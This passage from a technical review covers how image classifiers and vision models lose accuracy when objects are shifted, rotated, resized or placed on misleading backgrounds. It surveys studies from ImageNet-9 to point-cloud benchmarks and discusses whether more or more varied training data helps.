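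Tests can exclude the fill in several ways. Woehrer crops to the largest rectangle that fits inside the rotated image, because black corners would directly reveal the angle to a network. At 30°, this leaves 54% of a square picture. *TSS* (2020), a method for guaranteeing a classifier's answers under transformations, blacks out everything outside a central circle. The circle keeps 79% of a square picture and is unaffected by the fill, but this mask only works for rotations about the centre. For shifts, moving the cropping window avoids artificial fill.

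### Scenery as a clue

Shifting or rotating a whole photograph moves the background along with the object, so any clue in the background mostly stays in the picture. The clue disappears when the object appears in an unusual setting. Composite images can separate the object from its background, and much of the later work builds on ImageNet-9, a test set from *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020).

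They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and used software to cut out the main objects. They then pasted each object onto a background from another photograph, either of the same class or of a random one. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes with one trained only on the nine broad classes.

| Test images | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on nine classes |
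|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background of the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The difference between the two kinds of composite is the fairest measure of the background's effect, because both contain pasted objects. It is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. The difference between the original photographs and the composites with random backgrounds is about 20 points for both networks, but some of that comes from rough edges, imperfect cut-outs and the loss of each photograph's own scene.

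The nine-class network relies heavily on backgrounds. It recognises the class from the background alone 44% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why the 1,000-class network relies on backgrounds less. Training on finer classes reduced the difference in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds by only 2.3 points, and adding more training images for the same classes barely changed it.

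A wrong background also reduces accuracy more than a blank one. The nine-class network recognised 84.1% of objects on plain black but only 75.6% on random backgrounds. Plain black may be unusual in a photograph, but it isn't as strongly associated with another class as misleading scenery can be. Xiao and colleagues searched for harmful backgrounds and, for 87.5% of the objects, found one that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's.

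Training on random backgrounds removes the background as a clue to an object's class. A network trained on the original photographs scored 73.8% on same-class backgrounds and 53.6% on random ones. One trained on random backgrounds scored about the same on both (71.3% and 71.5%), but its accuracy on the original photographs was 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for the first network. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because scenery helps to identify objects in ordinary photographs.

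### Background, size and position together

*Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper) extends this method to object size and position with a test set called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. Each image shows the whole rectangle around an object, pasted at 56, 84 or 112 pixels on each side onto a background from which software had removed the original object. The rectangle is in the centre or the top right corner, on the object's own background or a random one, so the three sizes give twelve groups of images. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy.

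| Object size | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 45.79% | 36.74% | 11.83% | 6.78% |
| 84 pixels | 62.19% | 56.80% | 23.37% | 24.19% |
| 112 pixels | 72.43% | 70.22% | 55.85% | 55.62% |

Subtracting one group from another gives the cost of each change, in percentage points.

| Change | 56 pixels | 84 pixels | 112 pixels |
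|---|---|---|---|
| Own to random background, in the centre | 34 | 39 | 17 |
| Own to random background, in the corner | 30 | 33 | 15 |
| Centre to corner, own background | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Centre to corner, random background | 5 | −1 | 0 |

On average, a random background lowered accuracy by 28 points and a move to the corner lowered it by 3.5. Shrinking the object from 112 to 56 pixels lowered accuracy by 38 points on average, ranging from 27 when the object was in the centre of its own background to 49 when it was in the corner of a random one. A smaller reduction in size would cause a smaller drop. The other four networks that Fatima and colleagues tested were more sensitive to position, but a random background still lowered their accuracy much more on average (25 to 37 points) than a corner position did (5 to 10 points).

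The background penalty is about half as large for the largest objects as for the smallest. It doesn't fall steadily in between, partly because a network that recognises few small objects has less accuracy to lose. The trend is clearer in the share of accuracy each network keeps. When the object is in the centre of a random background, ResNet-50 keeps 26% of its accuracy if the object is 56 pixels wide, 38% at 84 pixels and 77% at 112. The other four networks follow the same pattern. A larger object gives the network more detail to use and covers more of the misleading background.

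Small objects and informative backgrounds also tend to occur together in ImageNet. When Fatima and colleagues removed the objects from the photographs, a ConvNeXt network correctly predicted the missing object's class somewhat more often if that class had low size and centre scores, though the correlation was weak.

Some backgrounds are much more misleading than others. In a second version of the test, Fatima and colleagues used objects from ten classes, mostly dog breeds, that the network can hardly identify from the background alone. They placed these objects on backgrounds from classes that it can easily identify that way, such as snorkel and volleyball. Even with the largest objects in the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.4% on their own backgrounds to 35.6% on the misleading ones. With the smallest objects in the corner, accuracy on the misleading backgrounds was zero.

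Further training on composites, which helped ResNet-50 with small objects, also reduced the background penalty for centred objects, from 34 points to 8 for the smallest and from 17 to 2 for the largest. The network may have learned to rely more on objects, or it may have learned to classify whatever is inside the pasted rectangle. Fatima and colleagues report no test on ordinary photographs that would distinguish these explanations.

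### The effect of the background alone

In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (November 2026), Karl Li varied the background while keeping object size and position fixed. Li cut cars, buses, dogs, trucks, cats, airplanes, horses and trains out of COCO photographs, scaled each to 134 pixels along its longer side, and centred it on a 224-pixel canvas. Li placed every object on eight backgrounds (sky, trees, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, buildings and clouds) and on plain grey.

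Real scenery lowered the accuracy of 20 ImageNet classifiers by about 11 points compared with a grey background, averaged over all 64 combinations of object and background. This drop measures only the net harm from the background. The penalties in *Corner Cases* are measured against the object's own background, so they also include the effect of losing helpful scenery.

Losses varied greatly between objects. Airplanes lost 51 points on buildings but only about 5 on sky or clouds. Dogs lost almost nothing on any background. Dogs may have lost less partly because ImageNet has 118 dog classes and Li accepted any of them as correct, whereas "airplane" corresponds to a single class. But "train" also corresponds to a single class, and trains lost only 2 points on average.

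Li then used one group of classifiers to look for the hardest way to assign the eight backgrounds to the eight objects, and tested that assignment on other classifiers and new photographs. Accuracy was 43.7% with the hardest assignment, 50.3% with random ones and 57.7% with the easiest. All three used the same objects and backgrounds, so the 14-point range comes entirely from the assignment.

Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused most of the drop from random to hardest backgrounds. Unfamiliar scenery can't be the whole explanation, because although the sea appears in only 2% of COCO's truck photographs, buildings appear in 37% of its airplane photographs. Buildings may make airplanes harder to classify because they fill the picture with detail or suggest other labels, though Li did not test either idea.

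More accurate classifiers generally lost less when the hardest assignment replaced random ones. VGG-16 lost 11.5 points, while EVA Giant, the most accurate classifier in the study at 88.9% on ImageNet, still lost 4.6 points.

### Checking for pasting artefacts

Pasting an object onto a new background can change a classifier's answer even if the background itself is harmless, because pasting leaves unnatural edges and often involves resizing. Xiao and colleagues control for this by subtracting the score on one set of composite images from the score on another. This works only if the artefacts are equally strong in both sets, but an object's edges may stand out more against a different kind of scene.

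Fatima and colleagues paste whole rectangles, which include some of the original scenery around the object, so even a "random" background leaves some of the old clues in place. When they cut along the object's outline instead, ResNet-50's accuracy on the largest centred objects fell from 72% to 55% on their own backgrounds and from 56% to 31% on random ones. They blame poor outlines, especially for small or thin objects such as insects, but the missing scenery could also contribute. For the largest centred objects, switching from their own backgrounds to random ones lowered accuracy by 24 points with outlines and 17 with rectangles, so the measured effect of the background depends on how researchers cut out the object.

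Li measured the effect of pasting by placing each object back over its own surroundings and comparing the result with the untouched image. A classifier passed if its number of correct answers, out of 800, changed by no more than 8. On the new photographs, 14 of the 20 classifiers in the test group passed. Four of the six that failed became more accurate after pasting, so pasting artefacts don't always make recognition harder.

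A small net change can result from larger changes in opposite directions. For an anti-aliased ResNet-50, one of the classifiers that passed, pasting corrected 16 answers and spoiled 11, a net gain of only 5. Li therefore also altered the edges of the pasted objects. Blurring them changed the drop on the hardest assignment from 6.5 to 6.2 points for all 20 classifiers, and trimming them by one pixel changed it from 6.6 to 6.8 points for the 14 that passed, so rough edges are unlikely to explain Li's result.

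## Does more, or more varied, training data help?

Classifiers trained on more images lose less accuracy when an object is small, tilted or near the edge of the image. But models trained on hundreds of millions or even billions of images are still sensitive to one-pixel shifts, and a good network trained on ImageNet alone can be just as stable. The kind of variety seems to matter more than the number of images, although very few experiments on photographs vary one without the other.

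### Invariance learned from ordinary photographs

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, trace most learned invariance to the variation already present in the training images. They compared a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer before and after training on ImageNet, with and without the usual augmentation (random crops and mirror images). Their score for each transformation is

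invariance = (b − d) / b

Here d is the distance between the network's features for an image and for its transformed copy, and b is the same distance for two unrelated images. If d is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means the transformation doesn't change the features.

Training raised the score for shifts in both networks, and augmentation added only a little more. The transformer scored slightly higher than the ResNet, although convolution is supposed to make shifts easy to handle. Training lowered the score for rotation and shear (slanting the picture), as one would expect when nearly all the photographs are upright.

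To test the link with the data more directly, Bouchacourt and colleagues took pairs of photographs from the same class, transformed one of them, and checked whether this made their features more similar. If it did, the transformation probably describes a way in which photographs of that class differ. Networks had mostly gained invariance to transformations of this kind. The transformation that increased similarity most for a class changed colour or lighting 78% of the time and was geometric 22% of the time. Rotation increased it most for velvet, wool and similar classes, since cloth has no right way up.

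This is good evidence that the photographs matter, but the experiment compared trained networks with untrained ones and never changed the dataset. Besides exposing a network to variety, training pushes unrelated images apart, which increases b and so raises the score even if d stays the same. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because the score for rotation fell. The check on pairs is also slightly circular, because it relies on the features of a network trained on the same photographs.

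Augmentation had a larger effect on accuracy than on invariance. Bouchacourt and colleagues split random cropping into its parts and trained a ResNet-18 with each.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 63.5% |
| Centred crops of random size | 67.8% |
| Crops of fixed size at random places | 67.9% |
| Random shifts of up to 30% | 69.1% |
| Random shifts, then centred crops of random size | 69.3% |
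| Standard random crops | 70.1% |

Standard cropping adds 6.6 points of accuracy, and shifts alone produced 5.7 of them. Either objects in ordinary test photographs vary enough in position that learning to handle shifts helps, or the shifts mainly stop the network from memorising its training images. We can't tell from accuracy which explanation is right.

### SI-Score: the same objects in many places

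Djolonga and colleagues varied the amount of data by training ResNets on between 1 million and 13 million photographs from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They then trained the models further on ImageNet itself. To test them, they built SI-Score, a set of 611,608 images made by pasting 614 cut-out objects from 62 classes onto 867 backgrounds, mostly nature scenes without a prominent object.

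| Part of SI-Score | What varies | What stays fixed | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 441 positions on a 21-by-21 grid | Upright, 20% of the image area | 479,184 |
| Size | 1% to 100% of the image area | Upright, centred | 92,884 |
| Rotation | 18 angles, 20° apart, at four sizes | Centred | 39,540 |

The score for each position is the network's accuracy there divided by its accuracy at its best positions. A network that recognises 80% of objects at its best positions and 40% in a corner scores 50% in that corner. As the training set grew, scores rose more near the edges than in the middle. Accuracy also became more even across angles and sizes, with the largest gains for objects covering 10% to 20% of the image. The bigger of the two networks, ResNet-101x3, was more robust and gained more from the extra data.

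Some objects in the location test are three-quarters outside the frame, but this missing content doesn't explain the result. The findings were similar when Djolonga and colleagues included only objects that were at least 75% in view.

A general improvement in recognition is harder to rule out. More data, combined with longer training, also reduced errors by 20% to 30% on most of the other robustness tests, including those with noise and blur. A network that recognises everything with larger margins will lose less accuracy under any change, whether or not it has learned anything about position. The larger datasets were also more varied. Neighbouring positions on SI-Score's grid are a twentieth of the image apart, so it can't detect the one-pixel failures described earlier.

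*SI-SCORE* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) used the same images to compare types of network, and found that design can affect sensitivity to position even when the training data stay the same. Two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet differed only in how their layers rescale values, yet one was clearly less sensitive to position. Vision transformers kept more of their accuracy near the edges of the image than ResNets with the same training data and similar ImageNet accuracy, possibly because the transformers use no zero padding.

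The CLIP result is better evidence that training data can reduce sensitivity to spatial transformations without improving recognition in general. A CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 was slightly less sensitive to position than an ordinary ResNet-50, and less sensitive to rotation, although its ImageNet accuracy was more than 10 points lower. CLIP's web images may be more varied, but it also learned from captions instead of class labels, which could explain the difference too. CLIP still recognized central objects better, so training on web data did not make it insensitive to position.

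### One-pixel shifts after billions of images

Some researchers have argued that robustness will come from huge training sets. Shifman and Weiss tested this claim on OpenCLIP, which was trained on 2 billion captioned images, and on DINOv2.

Most earlier tests use wrap-around shifts, and most networks built to resist shifts are designed for them. The shifted image contains exactly the same pixels as the original, so it is possible to design a network whose output is guaranteed not to change. That guarantee no longer holds when a real camera turns slightly, because new scenery enters the picture.

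Shifman and Weiss imitated the camera with a moving cropping window. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays in view wherever the window goes. For each one they asked two questions:

- Does the predicted label stay the same under every one-pixel shift?
- Does the nearest neighbour stay the same? This is the photograph, out of about 1,300 others from the same class, whose features are most similar.

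The table shows how often the answer was yes. AFC is a convolutional network designed to be fully invariant to wrap-around shifts.

| Model | Trained on | Label unchanged | Nearest neighbour unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | ImageNet | not reported | 37.21% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 86.45% | 46.33% |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet | 89.79% | 59.16% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 94.35% | 65.58% |
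| OpenCLIP | 2 billion captioned images | 85.37% | 57.01% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 93.45% | 62.42% |
| AFC | ImageNet | 97.28% | 89.77% |

A one-pixel shift can change the nearest neighbour for 38% of photographs in DINOv2 and 43% in OpenCLIP. These are worst-case figures, since a photograph is counted if any of the shifts changes its neighbour. A single random shift changed OpenCLIP's nearest neighbour 18% of the time and its label 5.6% of the time.

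The comparison with ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, is the strongest evidence that a large training set isn't enough. ConvNeXt-L was trained only on ImageNet, with less than a hundredth as many images as DINOv2, but was slightly more stable on both tests. However, DINOv2, which is a transformer, kept its nearest neighbour for 62% of photographs, compared with 37% for the plain vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Large-scale training may well help transformers catch up with good convolutional networks, though DINOv2's different training method may also account for some of the difference.

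### What a label can hide

The nearest neighbour changes far more often than the label because many different images share a label. Suppose a photograph of a golden retriever has a similarity of 0.912 to photograph A and 0.910 to photograph B. After a shift, the similarities are 0.909 and 0.911. The nearest neighbour has changed from A to B, but both show golden retrievers, so the label stays the same. The output of a classifier with 1,000 labels changes only when the image's features cross a boundary between classes.

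People now use models such as DINOv2 for much more than naming objects. Programs that search for similar pictures or sort retrievers by age depend on differences within a class, so a high label score is little assurance that they will be stable.

The neighbour test can exaggerate the problem, however, because it counts a near-tie as a failure. In the example, no similarity score changed by more than 0.003. Wani and colleagues instead measured how far the features that the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B uses to answer moved. Wrap-around shifts moved them by only 4% of the typical distance between unrelated images, and rotations moved them by 9%. Even these small movements changed some answers.

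Near-ties are probably not the full explanation either. With the same 1,300 candidates, AFC kept its nearest neighbour 90% of the time. Unless AFC's features happen to produce far fewer near-ties, the other networks' features must change more than necessary. The gap between labels and neighbours also widens with larger shifts. When Shifman and Weiss allowed shifts of up to nine pixels, DINOv2 kept its label for 84% of photographs but its nearest neighbour for only 27%.

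### Stability without more data

Shifman and Weiss also found a way to make DINOv2 much more stable without training it. Their method scores every possible 140-pixel crop of the 224-pixel image and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. The score depends only on the pixels inside the crop, so it stays the same if those pixels move elsewhere in the image. If the highest-scoring crop is still in view after a shift, and no newly visible crop scores higher, the network receives exactly the same input as before.

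A short calculation shows how often this must happen. A 224-pixel image contains 85 × 85 possible crops of that size. An image and all its one-pixel shifts contain 87 × 87 different crops between them, of which 83 × 83 appear in every version. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that all versions share it is

(83 / 87)² = 91%

The calculation holds for any network and any training data. In practice DINOv2 did better, because it often gives the same output for two slightly different crops. Its nearest neighbour stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for 95% of photographs, up from 62%. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4% because the network receives less of each picture.

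Changes to the network itself can also bring large gains without more data, as Michaeli and Soudry showed with their alias-free transformer.

### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the nearest-neighbour test on models released since. The closest evidence comes from vision-language models, which train on very large collections of pictures and text. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* took pictures paired with short questions and applied eight horizontal wrap-around shifts of up to 16 pixels, and rotations of 30° in each direction. The table shows how often at least one of these transformations changed the model's answer.

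| Model | Shifts | Rotations |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 11% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 14% | 27% |
| InternVL | 14% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 15% |

The most stable model, LLaVA-1.5, is also the oldest, but its stability is not a reason to prefer it. It shrinks pictures to 336 pixels, which can make a shift smaller before the picture reaches the network. A weak model can also look stable because it gives the same answer whatever the picture shows. Of the eight models Wani and colleagues tested, the one whose answers changed least was also the least accurate, at 33%.

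Wani and colleagues also found that bigger models in the same family were no more stable. The share of pictures for which at least one change altered the answer rose from 47% to 67% between the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, and from 38% to 48% between the two smallest versions of Qwen3-VL. These totals are weak evidence about spatial stability alone, because the changes included text written across the picture telling the model what to answer, which did more damage than any shift or rotation. A bigger model also doesn't necessarily have more training data. Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies.

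### Does augmentation teach a general rule?

A network trained on shifted pictures might learn that position never matters, or it might only learn to recognise those pictures in more places. Azulay and Weiss tried to find out which by training ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 in three ways:

1. with no augmentation
2. on pictures shrunk and placed at random on a black background
3. on pictures enlarged and then cropped at random

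Azulay and Weiss then moved test pictures of many sizes by one pixel. Each kind of augmentation helped mainly with pictures prepared in the same way as the training pictures. Training on shifted enlarged pictures did little for shrunken ones, although the shift was the same. Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that the networks had learned a general rule. This could also explain why Engstrom and colleagues gained so little from ordinary augmentation on ImageNet, where pictures vary much more.

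The conclusion is a little too strong. Pictures of an unfamiliar size, like atypical photographs, may simply lead networks to give competing labels nearly equal scores more often. The network that Biscione and Bowers trained on letters in scattered positions could recognise digits in new places, so some of what networks learn about position carries over to new objects, at least when the objects are simple and similar in size.

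Robustness to rotation seems to carry over much less well. In *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) trained networks on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 388 people. The training data included both normal and transformed photographs of some people, but only normal photographs of the rest. They then tested the networks on transformed photographs of the second group. They did this for 12 transformations, including blur, noise, colour changes, halving the picture's width, and rotations of 90° and 180°.

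The more people the network saw transformed in training, the better it recognised transformed pictures of people it had seen only untransformed. For colour changes, seeing a few people transformed was enough. For rotations, accuracy on the remaining people rose by only a few points, even after the network had seen very many people rotated. Squeezing carried over to new people better than rotation did, but worse than most of the other changes. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that geometric changes are harder because they rearrange the parts of a face, and large rotations rearrange them most.

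Part of the failure comes from the design of the experiment. If only five people appear upside down in training, being upside down is a strong clue that a picture shows one of those five. The networks learned to use this clue. When few people had been transformed in training, accuracy on those people was close to 100%, and the networks mostly mistook transformed pictures of anyone else for one of them. The test therefore measures this shortcut as well as the failure to learn a general rule. Biscione and Bowers saw something similar when each letter appeared in only one area of the canvas. But the shortcut was also available for blur and colour, which carried over to other people much better, so rotation must present some extra difficulty.

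Zaidi and colleagues also looked inside the networks. For each unit that responded to an image, they compared its activity before and after the transformation:

h = 1 − |f(T(x)) − f(x)| / (f(T(x)) + f(x))

The invariance score measures how little a unit's activity changes when a face is transformed. A unit whose activity goes from 0.6 to 0.4 scores 0.8, and one whose activity drops to 0 scores 0. High scores went with good results on people whose transformed faces were not in the training data, but were not necessary for good results on people whose transformed faces were. A network can evidently recognise a rotated face without invariance, perhaps by using separate units for upright and rotated faces. High accuracy after augmentation is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to ignore the transformation.

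A transformation may also carry over better between categories that look alike. On FaceScrub, accuracy on the untransformed group rose steadily as the number of transformed people increased. On ImageNet, whose categories differ much more, each additional transformed category helped less than the one before. Zaidi and colleagues attribute the difference to faces resembling each other. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different networks and numbers of categories. The comparison covers only blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps mainly the fine detail) and two kinds of noise. It leaves out rotation because the researchers couldn't keep the natural variation in the angles of ImageNet objects out of training.

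### Augmentation helps some classes and harms others

Average accuracy hides large differences between classes. In experiments by Bouchacourt and colleagues, random crops raised the average but lowered accuracy for about 12% of ImageNet classes, by as much as 22 points. In 2022, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported losses of up to 20 points. They tried to avoid these losses by augmenting only the classes that benefited, but accuracy on the other classes still fell.

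*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) explains why cropping training images can lower accuracy on some classes. Standard cropping can select as little as 8% of a photograph and enlarge it. A crop of a car may show little except a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network learns to predict "car" for images of wheels, and accuracy on the separate class "wheel" falls. Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped doesn't help, because the misleading examples come from the car photographs.

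Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with crops of different minimum sizes and found 83 classes that lost more than 4 percentage points of accuracy with the strongest cropping. Many of these losses were due to the labels. ImageNet allows only one correct answer per photograph, even when the photograph shows two objects or fits two categories. With newer annotations that accept every reasonable answer, only 37 classes lost more than 4 points and none lost more than 11. For barn spiders, strong cropping lowered accuracy from 63% to 47% by the original labels but gave the best result by the newer ones. Some of the remaining losses may be chance, since ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class and 4 points is two photographs.

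Kirichenko and colleagues used this explanation to develop a better remedy. They applied milder cropping to the classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car", and accuracy on the harmed classes rose by 2.5 points.

All these figures are for unmodified photographs, so they don't show whether the harmed classes also became less stable under shifts. They do show that more variety isn't always better. A transformation is useful in training if the pictures it produces still belong to the class. This depends on the class, since a rotated picture of velvet still looks like velvet, but a rotated 6 can look like a 9.

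### Amount or the right kind of variety?

More photographs of the same kind are unlikely to teach a network about transformations that photographers avoid. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a small layer on DINOv2's features to label every pixel of a photograph, and scored the overlap between predicted and true regions (1 is perfect). The score was 0.762 on untouched photographs and 0.760 after a wrap-around shift, but 0.456 after a quarter-turn and 0.476 with the picture upside down. They turned the features back before scoring, so misalignment with the true regions did not lower the scores. DINOv2's 142 million training images evidently prepared it far better for shifts than for rotations, although some of the drop may come from the small layer, which was also trained only on upright pictures.

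*Tilt your Head* (2024) describes a method that helps a trained classifier undo transformations at test time. The method greatly improved the performance of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet on SI-Score's rotated objects, but did not improve it on objects of different sizes and slightly worsened it on objects in different places. The researchers suggest that ImageNet already varies enough in size and position. This seems to conflict with Azulay and Weiss's finding that ImageNet is extremely biased in both. Random crops may reconcile the two claims, because they add variety in size and position during training but not in orientation.

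The best direct evidence that variety helps comes from small experiments, such as the one with scattered letters, which did not need millions of photographs. But varying only a few objects is not enough for harder transformations. The AlexNet that Alcorn and colleagues trained on unusual poses of 30 objects still failed on most poses of new objects. The number of different objects shown transformed in training probably matters most, and a larger dataset helps if it increases that number.

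Augmentation can easily supply this variety for shifts and for rotations in the plane of the picture, because software can apply them to every photograph. It can't supply new viewpoints, since a photograph of the front of a bus doesn't show its underside. Training on new viewpoints requires more photographs or 3D models, and a method that uses them. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared how robust the features of several large models were to moving the camera around an object. DINOv3 did best, followed by DINOv2 and the original DINO. SigLIP2, which learned to match pictures with text, did much worse than even the original DINO, which was trained on a smaller scale than its successors. The DINO models learn by matching different altered versions of the same picture, which may be why their features change less with the viewpoint.

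## How far do findings from a few benchmarks generalise?

Classifiers make errors under spatial transformations on most kinds of image that researchers have tested, so this basic finding generalises well. Rankings of models generalise less reliably, because the most robust network on one dataset can be among the least robust on another. Claims that a particular dataset property causes the errors have the weakest support, since few experiments change one property while holding the others constant.

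### Fragility, ranking and cause

Suppose network B keeps more of its accuracy than network A when researchers rotate CIFAR-10 images, and both keep more on STL-10, whose images are larger. A reader could conclude that classifiers are fragile under rotation, that B is more robust than A, or that low resolution causes the fragility. The finding of fragility generalises if classifiers also fail on new kinds of image when those are rotated. The ranking generalises if B is still more robust than A after both have trained in the same way on a new dataset. Showing that low resolution is the cause requires changing only the resolution.

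Even fragility has exceptions. Rotating aerial photographs, for example, hardly affected several of the classifiers discussed earlier.

Rankings of classifiers by ordinary accuracy usually carry over to new photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compared classifiers on a newly collected test set, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among the classifier's five best guesses. On one version of the new set, none of the 13 best models moved more than one place in the ranking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a similar pattern on later datasets, where accuracy drops sharply but the order of the models stays mostly the same.

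The pattern is weaker for images that look less like ImageNet's. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) examined datasets of wildlife-camera photographs, retinal scans, microscope images of cells and pictures of diseased cassava leaves, among others. For these four, accuracy on other real-world datasets was a better predictor of the models' ranking than ImageNet accuracy. All of this evidence concerns untransformed images, so rankings of spatial robustness could vary more between datasets.

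### Skin lesions and mammograms

*Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness* (Paschali, Simson and colleagues, 2019) compared three networks on two medical datasets. Dermofit has 1,300 photographs of skin lesions in ten classes. DDSM has 11,617 regions cut from mammograms, which radiologists labelled normal, benign or malignant. All three networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

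The table gives two measures of robustness, and higher is better for both. The first is the average size of the smallest harmful transformation that ManiFool, the gradient-based search described earlier, found. The second is retained accuracy under random affine transformations (combinations of shifting, turning, scaling and slanting) for networks trained without augmentation.

| Network | Skin lesions: ManiFool | Skin lesions: retained | Mammograms: ManiFool | Mammograms: retained |
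|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.13 | 88% | 1.51 | 87% |
| VGG16 | 2.66 | 93% | 1.24 | 31% |
| InceptionV3 | 3.39 | 76% | 1.24 | 58% |

These results support the claim that classifiers are fragile, but they count against a fixed ranking of networks. On either measure, the best network for skin lesions is not the best for mammograms. VGG16 retained the most accuracy on skin lesions, but its accuracy on mammograms fell from 79% to 24%, which is worse than random guessing among three classes.

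The ranking also depends on the measure. On skin lesions, InceptionV3 ranks first by ManiFool and last by retained accuracy. The two measures can disagree because ManiFool searches for the nearest harmful transformation, while random sampling shows how common harmful transformations are. Paschali and colleagues also computed the ManiFool scores on separately trained copies of the networks, so differences between training runs may have contributed.

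Much of the gap on mammograms came from the lack of augmentation. After training with random rotations and mirror images, VGG16 classified 65% of the transformed mammograms correctly, and the three networks were within 5 points of each other. A ranking of networks trained without augmentation may therefore be a poor predictor of how they would compare in use.

Even the ranking of networks by ordinary accuracy changed between two collections of skin lesion images. Paschali and colleagues took three networks trained on Dermofit without augmentation and tested them on HAM10000, a larger collection that shares seven of its classes. Accuracy fell from 73–75% to 19–28%, and the order of the networks reversed. However, the original order may have been due to chance, because the networks were only about 2 percentage points apart on roughly 390 test images.

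Dermofit and DDSM differ in image type, number of classes and amount of training data (about 900 images against 8,000). Any of these differences could have changed the ranking, so these results don't identify a cause.

### Point clouds from five sources

A point cloud represents an object as a set of points in three-dimensional space, like those recorded by a depth sensor. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2027) compares ten networks on five point-cloud datasets. ModelNet40 and ShapeNet contain computer-designed shapes, ABO contains products, and ScanObjectNN and S3DIS contain scans of real interiors. The benchmark uses ten classes from each dataset (seven from S3DIS) and 1,024 points per object.

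The researchers trained each network separately on each collection and measured how much its internal description of an object changed under rotation. Their score, drift, is the description's similarity to the original at 80° minus its similarity at 120°. The table shows drift when objects tilt, for the five standard networks and for RIConv, which is rotation-invariant by design.

| Network | ModelNet40 | ShapeNet | ABO | ScanObjectNN | S3DIS |
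|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.262 | 0.117 | 0.251 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| PointNet++ | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.073 | −0.016 |
| DGCNN | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.261 | 0.098 | 0.028 |
| PointMLP | 0.045 | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.156 | −0.028 |
| PointTransformer | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.342 | 0.115 | −0.018 |
| RIConv | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

PointNet has the highest drift on ModelNet40 and the lowest of the standard networks on ShapeNet, although its drift there is only negligibly lower than PointNet++'s. PointMLP moves from second lowest on ModelNet40 to second highest on ShapeNet. Both datasets contain computer-designed shapes, so the type of data doesn't explain these changes in rank.

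The rankings are more stable than they appear from these two columns. On ShapeNet, ABO and ScanObjectNN, PointNet and PointNet++ always have the lowest drift of the standard networks, DGCNN is in the middle, and PointMLP and PointTransformer have the highest. ModelNet40 is the exception, but its training procedure was also slightly different. The researchers kept the version of each network that did best on held-out examples for ModelNet40, and the version that did best on the training examples for the other collections. Some of the dataset's apparent effect could therefore come from the training procedure, or from chance differences between training runs.

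Low drift also doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because drift ignores any damage that rotation has already done by 80°. The small drift values on S3DIS therefore don't show that networks handle tilted objects well there. On ModelNet40, drift and loss of accuracy ranked the networks similarly when objects turned about the vertical axis, but Chowdhury and colleagues had no matching accuracy tests for the other collections.

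Invariance built into a network carried over to all five collections. Drift was close to zero for all three rotation-invariant networks and for two equivariant ones, whichever axis the objects were rotated about. This is expected, because the invariance comes from the network's mathematics, not its training examples. It is easier to guarantee for point clouds than for photographs, because rotating a set of points loses no information, while rotating a photograph cuts off its corners and blends its pixels.

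Rankings can change even within one dataset. Chowdhury and colleagues retrained their networks to give similar descriptions of an object before and after damage, then tested them on 15 kinds of damage to ModelNet40 shapes, only some of them spatial. PointMLP was the most accurate network in one of three training runs and PointNet++ in the other two. The choice of classes also affected the size of the gap between networks. RIConv++ (a successor to RIConv) led PointNet++ by 2 points in the first run, and by 14 points when the researchers repeated the comparison with ten different ModelNet40 classes.

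The choice of classes also affects how fragile networks appear. Chowdhury and colleagues left out bottles, vases and cones because these objects look almost the same when rotated about the vertical axis and would have made every network look more robust.

### Letters, drawings and photographs

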